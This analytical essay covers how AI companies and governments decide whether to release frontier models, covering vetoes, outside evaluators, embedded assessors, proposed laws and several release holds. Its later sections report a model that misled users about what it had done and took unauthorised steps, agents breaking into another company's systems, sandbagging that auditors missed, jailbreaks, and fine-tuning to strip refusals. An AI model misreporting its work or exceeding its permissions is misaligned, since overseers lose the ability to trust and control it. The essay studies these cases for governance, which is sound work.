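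Individual vetoes thus stop 29 more defective models but also hold 219 more sound ones, or roughly 8 for each extra defective model stopped. They are worth having if releasing a defective model is more than about 8 times as bad as holding a sound one. That is plausible for a defect that could help someone build a weapon, but much less plausible for an irritating writing style. A company could reasonably use individual vetoes for severe risks and leave ordinary product decisions to a majority or a manager.

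These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often release reviewers at AI companies make either mistake. Companies could start measuring this by giving reviewers a mix of files on sound models and on models with planted defects, and recording each reviewer's verdict before the group discusses them.

### When reviewers must prove danger

Even a competent reviewer who appears to have a veto can fail if the burden of proof shifts. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and they worried that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would not work properly. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

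NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's team left the conference call to discuss it. A senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, although the engineers had not changed their minds. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another vice president signed it and faxed it from Utah. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

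The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that his side had to prove at the meeting that the launch was unsafe. In a normal flight review, the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. Nobody had formally changed that rule, but the managers reversed it in practice by treating the lack of conclusive proof of danger as a reason to proceed.

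The engineers' evidence did have a weakness. O-rings had also suffered damage on a flight at 75°F, and this made it look as though temperature might not matter. But the discussion that night concentrated on flights with damage and paid too little attention to those without it. The Commission later counted both. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was

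7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This was strong evidence of a connection, although it could not show that the seals would fail the next morning. A rule of "held until shown safe" would have been enough to stop the launch.

A reviewer with doubts about an AI model could easily face the same demand, and the testers' vague unease about the GPT-4o update was not enough to stop it. A release form could preserve the burden of proof by asking the signatory what evidence shows that the model meets the standard. Asking only whether anyone knows of a reason to stop the launch encourages people to go ahead simply because they don't know of one.

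McDonald's refusal also shows that a veto has little effect if the company can get the signature from someone else. A release rule should therefore specify who can replace a signatory and require the replacement to answer the first person's objections in writing.

Those objections also need to reach the people who make the final decision. The Commission found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition. Under its current policy, Anthropic sends the internal feedback on a Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Trust. This protection is useful if the feedback includes the original objections and not only a summary that softens them.

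### When a release goes round the signatory

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a release gate that required joint approval. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described the two companies' Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first such deployment the board reviewed.

In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

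*The Wall Street Journal* described two other problems in March 2025. According to its reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he told her he had not said this.

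The India test is the best established of these cases because Microsoft confirmed it. The other two come from accounts of a bitter dispute over Altman's leadership, and outsiders cannot examine the underlying records. All three are old and do not show how OpenAI or Microsoft makes release decisions now. But they are useful examples of what a gate has to withstand. In the India test, the model reached users before the reviewers saw it. The other two cases concerned what approval existed and whether the release needed any. None of the three involved a reviewer misjudging the evidence.

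Medicine manufacturers guard against the first problem by keeping a batch in quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies it. An AI developer could similarly program its release system to serve a model to users, including a partner's users, only if that exact version has a valid approval. The people who approve releases, not the product team, would control the approvals. The system would notify the board immediately of any emergency override.

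A register would help with the other two. The Directive requires manufacturers to keep the Qualified Person's register up to date and available to inspectors for at least five years. If OpenAI's directors had been able to consult a register of approvals and exemptions that named the person responsible for each, Toner could have checked the claim about the three enhancements without asking Altman's staff for proof.

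## Should a government or outside evaluator be able to block a release?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, everyone with formal authority over a release works for the company, sits on its board or, in Anthropic's case, belongs to a trust the company set up. Outsiders can have up to four powers: to see how the developer built and checked the model, to test the model themselves, to publish what they find, and to stop the release.

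An outsider may have only some of the powers to test a model, publish the results and stop a release. An evaluator who can test a model but not publish the results can warn only the developer. A government with the power to stop a release may end up acting on a tip if it has seen none of the evidence.

### Who can stop a release now

Only two authorities in the table can stop or withdraw a frontier model: the European Commission, under the EU AI Act, and the US government, through export controls. Neither requires developers to get approval before launch.

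| Arrangement | See | Test | Publish | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Some results | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Some results | No |
| White House review under the June 2026 order | If the developer agrees | For up to 30 days before release | Unclear | No |
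| White House Accord, September 2026 | An external auditor that the company hires | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by legal demand | Yes, by legal demand | Within confidentiality rules | Yes |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers' own reports | No | Developers publish their own reports | No |
| US export controls | No | No | No | Yes, in effect |

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates models that developers choose to submit. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessments and that developers can withdraw at any time. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers, and no British law lets it demand a model or delay a launch.

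On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order meant to give the US government access to advanced models before their public release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) puts the final period at about a month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). The White House has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers look for or what happens if a model does badly.

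Ten days later, the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak and reported it to administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government had not found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models, and it took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

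The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, adds no power to block a release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

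The companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord nonbinding. The dates will at least make it easy to notice if a company falls behind. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the deadlines gives that auditor any authority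 over releases.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if these don't settle whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model, including by requiring access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

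However, the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a new general-purpose model, so they can release it unless the Commission intervenes. This matters most for open-weights models, because a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission would need to act before the launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while the government can check their claims. California can seek penalties from a company that breaks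 these rules, but it cannot block a model's release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and cannot be used to block a release either. New York's legislature first passed a version that prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition was dropped when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

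### How long outsiders get

When evaluators need a developer's agreement to test a model, the developer also decides how long they get. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had recently given some staff and outside testers only days. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, which it warned was relatively short. A guaranteed month would therefore give some testers more time than they have had in the past, although it is a third of what the draft order proposed.

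A month may still be too short for the hardest questions. Three people working full time could put in about 480 hours in a month. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment had up to half that and did no better than guessing. A month is more useful for testing whether a model can carry out a known kind of cyberattack.

Reviewers would also have several models to test at once. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Giving each 30 days would take 120 days of review in about 35 days, so the government would need three or four teams for Google alone. It could spend less time on minor updates, but it would need a way to tell which updates are minor before testing them.

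Outsiders can have even less time inside a company. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that those agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

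### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can learn how its systems work before a deadline. In September 2026, after Anthropic committed to hosting them, Altman promised that OpenAI would also host assessors and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI named the first four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

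| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
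| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | It sees only selected evaluations and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce warns that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

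Transluce controls the conclusions in its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if its findings persuaded OpenAI not to release a model, the public might never learn from Transluce what was wrong.

Apollo has similar restrictions. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. That right is valuable because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused to provide some training records can treat a reassuring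 conclusion about training with more caution.

Critics argue that OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone from reporting a problem.

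Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

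OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

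The critics are right that OpenAI's present terms fall well short of the employee-like access it promised two months earlier. OpenAI has good reason to protect its trade secrets and users' data, and a pilot can reasonably start small, but this does not explain why it made that promise. A six-week visit also cannot show what changes in the week before a launch. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern.

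The timing of publication also affects how useful a finding is to outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. But if the same delay applied to evidence that a model deceives its developer, the model could reach customers before they learned of that evidence.

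None of the assessors can stop a release. Their closest route to doing so is through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay one. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee and will give it the full, unredacted report. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment for early 2027, which should also cover how evaluation results affect release decisions. The first assessment leaves this out.

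### Proposals for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes binding rules for frontier models. He argues that transparency laws made sense while the risks were unclear, but that these models now need testing similar to that for aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

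He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His outline for a law now includes mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and limits on how quickly companies can use new models to build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he still wants the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. Some politicians think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

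Sexton proposes mandatory vetting too, and discusses two ways to organise it. CAISI could decide on releases itself, with a budget of at least $100 million a year, or the government could license private auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations, to check developers' claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

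These proposals differ on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless someone finds a serious danger. Sexton objects that nobody has to decide before release whether to block a model. He wants an independent evaluation to determine whether each model is safe to release. Amodei's June essay contains both standards. He wants to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", but elsewhere he would let the government act if it determined that a model's risks were unacceptable. Under the second wording, an evaluator that ran out of time would have no grounds to hold the model.

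A law would also have to settle whether clearance protects a developer from liability if its model later causes harm. The developer could argue in court that the government had approved the model. Amodei argues, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care. This rule would preserve the developer's incentive to look for defects that the reviewer missed.

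Congress is unlikely to pass a strong law soon. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that after the November elections Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join if every Democrat agreed. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

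### Can a regulator judge a frontier model?

A common objection to a government veto is that regulators know less than the companies they would regulate. CAISI's small budget supports this objection, although Congress could increase it. Experienced staff are harder to find, because government and industry are hiring from the same small group of people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

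A regulator needs less expertise if the developer has to prove that its model is safe to release. The regulator can ask for a safety case, hire specialists to challenge it, and refuse clearance when an important claim lacks evidence. But it still has to recognise a weak argument, and thezvi doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

Aircraft regulators have long dealt with this shortage by delegating work to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing.

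MCAS, a software system on the MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In Boeing's early safety documents, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds, and key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

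A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. Minutes from 2013 show Boeing staff planning to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because that might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the plan.

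The FAA had full power to stop the MAX but failed to use it because it was relying on outdated information about the aircraft and on people whose employer wanted a quick approval. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position if it reviewed an early version of a model and the developer then trained it further or gave it new tools. A licence to release should therefore apply only to the version the evaluators tested, and the developer should have to report every later change.

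The FRONTIER Act's auditors would work outside the developer but still be paid by it, which Sexton warns could turn them into rubber stamps. The government could reduce this risk by collecting the fee from the developer and choosing the auditor itself, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for reporting problems. Congress took a step toward this for aircraft in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and restricted delegation on critical design features.

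The MAX case also supports having more than one authority. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed the next day, but the FAA waited until 13 March. The European Commission could play a similar role for AI models, although it would help less if it relied on an American evaluator's tests, the way other aviation regulators had relied on the FAA's certification.

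Even so, the FAA had a risk threshold, which AI regulators lack. Under its rules, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for a frontier model, or on a way to show that a model meets one. A law could let a regulator refuse a licence, but the regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

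### Political pressure and large companies

The Fable 5 directive shows why people worry about political control. Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had already broken down, and Sexton asks whether the administration would have responded the same way to a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The administration may have had a good reason for any difference, but without an explanation outsiders cannot tell. Political pressure can also get a favoured company's dangerous model through review.

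Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. This is too harsh on Amodei's proposals as a whole. In the June essay, he proposes limiting the government's power to four risks and requiring protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But he does not specify those protections, which would matter a great deal.

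Fairly simple protections would require the agency to publish its reasons, apply the same test to models with similar capabilities, and let the developer appeal quickly to a court. Sexton also wants any block on a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible. For example, an emergency order could expire after 30 days unless the agency produced evidence for renewing it. Under these rules, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 at once, but it would soon have had to test whether GPT-5.5 had the same weakness.

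Private auditors would provide only partial protection against political interference, because the FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The US government can also already use export controls to restrict a model without any of these safeguards, so defeating a new law would not necessarily leave release decisions to the companies. A law with clear limits could make government interference more predictable, but only if it also restricted the use of export controls to bypass those limits.

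Le Pogam's other objection is that large companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. This deserves attention because Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic if they burdened smaller companies more. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, since few can afford that much of it. The burden would fall mainly on a newcomer about to become a serious competitor.

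The same long review would hurt that newcomer more than an established company, which could keep selling its previous model for those 90 days while the newcomer might have nothing to sell. Public funding would help with the cost of the tests, and a firm deadline would help with the delay. But if the model passes automatically at the deadline, a developer benefits from supplying its evidence slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the evaluators have the model, the tools and the records they asked for.

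## What has happened when developers held a model back?

Some developers have held models back without any regulator telling them to. OpenAI announced three such holds between July 2025 and September 2026. Two ended in a release, and one ended when OpenAI gave up on the launch. Anthropic disclosed another hold in November 2026, which seems to be continuing.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, at writing and at managing complex jobs without help, and it was less likely to give up when a task got hard.

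But OpenAI's researchers found during internal testing that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes went beyond what they had authorised. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. The update that made the model more useful had therefore also made it less honest.

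CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 of its tasks. In 90 of them the obstacle is a glitch, such as a broken link, that the user would want the agent to work around. In the other 10 it is a real limit, such as a folder the user has not allowed the agent to open. An agent that stops at every obstacle needlessly leaves 90 tasks unfinished, while one that always pushes on breaks 10 limits. Training that only rewards persistence makes the agent more likely to push on in both cases. To reduce both kinds of error, the agent has to learn to tell glitches from limits, or to ask when it is unsure.

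This explains the unauthorised steps better than the dishonesty, because an agent can persist with a task and still report truthfully what it did. Both problems could have come from training that rewarded tasks that merely looked finished, since that would encourage the model to push past limits and to overstate its results. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it announced its decision.

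It is unclear who made that decision. It fits better with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch than with the company's April 2025 framework. Neither failing corresponds to any of that framework's capability thresholds. Jain called the company's standard for safety and alignment "extremely high", but OpenAI did not publish the rate of misleading reports it had found or the rate it would accept.

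Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision and wanted to know more about it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, and said that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it a small step and asked for enforceable rules led by governments.

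Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison supports the hold, but people would also expect a carmaker to know how often the brakes fail. Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, so a modest rate of overstepping could become a larger problem when hundreds work together.

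OpenAI gave no new release date. It hoped to reuse the base model (the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour) for future versions of GPT-6, which suggests that the company blamed the later training. There is no sign that OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra by early December. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, published around the end of November, lists the halted rollout among the year's incidents and mentions no later release.

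Better scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed will not be enough to clear any successor built on the same base. Barez points out that training on those tests may leave the underlying problem in place, and he wants evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations. A convincing clearance would therefore use tests that the training team had not seen.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had also held back GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, because of its capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

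The company treated its uncertainty as a reason to hold the model, which applies the rule "held until shown safe" to a capability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. The quotation is weak evidence for that, because it is about the pace of safety work and doesn't mention any particular behaviour.

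The framework had no ready standard for clearing such a model. It describes the safeguards a model needs at the High level, but at Critical it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out the requirements while holding the model. It strengthened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, along with some training.

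Writing a standard this late is risky because the writers know which model is waiting and roughly what it can pass. But OpenAI may have had little choice, since it is hard to specify protections against abilities that no model has yet shown. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by publishing the standard before assessing Astra against it, or by having people with no stake in the launch write it.

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later. The investigation had confirmed the worry that started the hold, but OpenAI cleared the model because it considered the new protections adequate. It opened access in steps, reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and gave everyone else a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

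The clearance therefore depends on the safeguards continuing to work. The model behind the public version still has the abilities that led to the Critical rating, and a reliable jailbreak could give users access to them. OpenAI could then change the filters or withdraw the model.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models at about the same time. Axios reports that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. The two companies assessed different models, so both could have been right. But each applied its own standard, and outsiders had no common measure for comparing the results.

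### OpenAI's open-weights model

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weights language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it would not have been able to change the filters after release. On 11 July, days before the planned launch, Altman postponed it without setting a new date. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. He did not say that anyone had found a defect.

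OpenAI was able to withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update within days. If OpenAI had released the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them could have kept using the model indefinitely.

Users of an open-weights model can remove its refusals with further training, so good behaviour in the original version is weak evidence about what people will do with it. OpenAI therefore needed to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make its model.

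*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to estimate these risks through what they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models, to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

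They compared the altered models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the High level in both areas. The altered models generally did worse than o3. Compared with other open-weights models, they offered slightly more capability in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High. According to the model card, outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

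OpenAI published both models on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's announcement. Its documents do not make clear which tests it ran during the delay, so it is hard to tell how much the extra time contributed.

Malicious fine-tuning addresses the elicitation gap well because the developer tries to bring out the dangerous ability instead of waiting to see whether it appears. But the result covers only the training methods and tools of summer 2025. This limit matters most for open-weights releases, because attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for years. The comparison with existing open-weights models is also less reassuring than the comparison with the High threshold, because it measures only marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds to what those models already pose.

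### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic held models back because its safeguards were not ready. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests and replies for signs of harmful use. He explains that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

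Many reports confused the release pause with Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. CyberScoop's headline and opening apply the six-week delay to the release of the latest model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* correctly treats them as separate decisions. The six weeks and the January review apply to the training delay. The release pause lasts until the classifiers are good enough, and Amodei gives no date for that.

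A filter that was adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it works exactly as well as before. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a month and the classifier misses 5% of them, so that 50 get an answer. If 1 answer in 1,000 from the old model leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.05 a month

If 5 in 1,000 answers from a more capable model lead to serious harm, the classifier can miss only 1% of dangerous requests for the risk to stay the same. A developer could get closer to that by making the classifier stricter, but it would then also block more harmless requests. To catch more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones, the developer needs a better classifier and has to hold the model back until that classifier is ready.

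This kind of hold can end without any change to the model. That makes clearance easier to define than it was for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a developer can measure how many staged misuse attempts a filter catches and how many innocent requests it blocks. The passage CyberScoop quotes gives neither figure and does not name the models on hold.

The pause did not cover everything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay was published. The pause either began after those launches or applied only to other models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. By the beginning of December, there were no reports that Anthropic had lifted the pause.

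### What started and ended each hold

| Hold | What triggered it | Standard | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weights models, July to August 2025 | A wish for more tests before an irreversible step | The High threshold, applied to deliberately altered models | OpenAI's leadership, with a review by the Safety Advisory Group | Tests that found the models below High |
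| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Safeguards that OpenAI considered adequate for a Critical model | OpenAI; individuals unclear | New controls and restricted cyber access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misleading reports and unauthorised steps in internal tests | An unpublished "bar" | OpenAI; individuals unclear | OpenAI abandoned the launch |
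| New Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers below standard | An unpublished standard for classifiers | Anthropic; individuals unclear | Nothing by early December, as far as is known |

In all four cases, the developer's stated reason came from its own assessment before release, and no developer cited harm to users. Incidents may still have influenced the decisions, since OpenAI announced the hold on GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

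The concern about GPT-6 Astra came from a capability assessment, a standard part of OpenAI's process. The open-weights hold began with a judgement that the company had not tested enough, and Anthropic's hold began with an assessment of its filters. Accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra differ in emphasis. Mediafax describes a model that fell short in internal tests, while KTVU describes concerns that researchers voiced. Both are probably true, because someone has to judge whether a test result is bad enough to matter.

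It would still be useful to know whether the warning first came from a routine test or from a researcher who thought a transcript looked odd. OpenAI can run a routine test on every future model, and other developers can copy it, but if the warning depended on one researcher, the next such problem may get through when that person is busy. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because OpenAI acted on the warning, which it had not done with the GPT-4o update. The hold is also some evidence against thezvi's doubt that developers' pre-release tests can stop a release.

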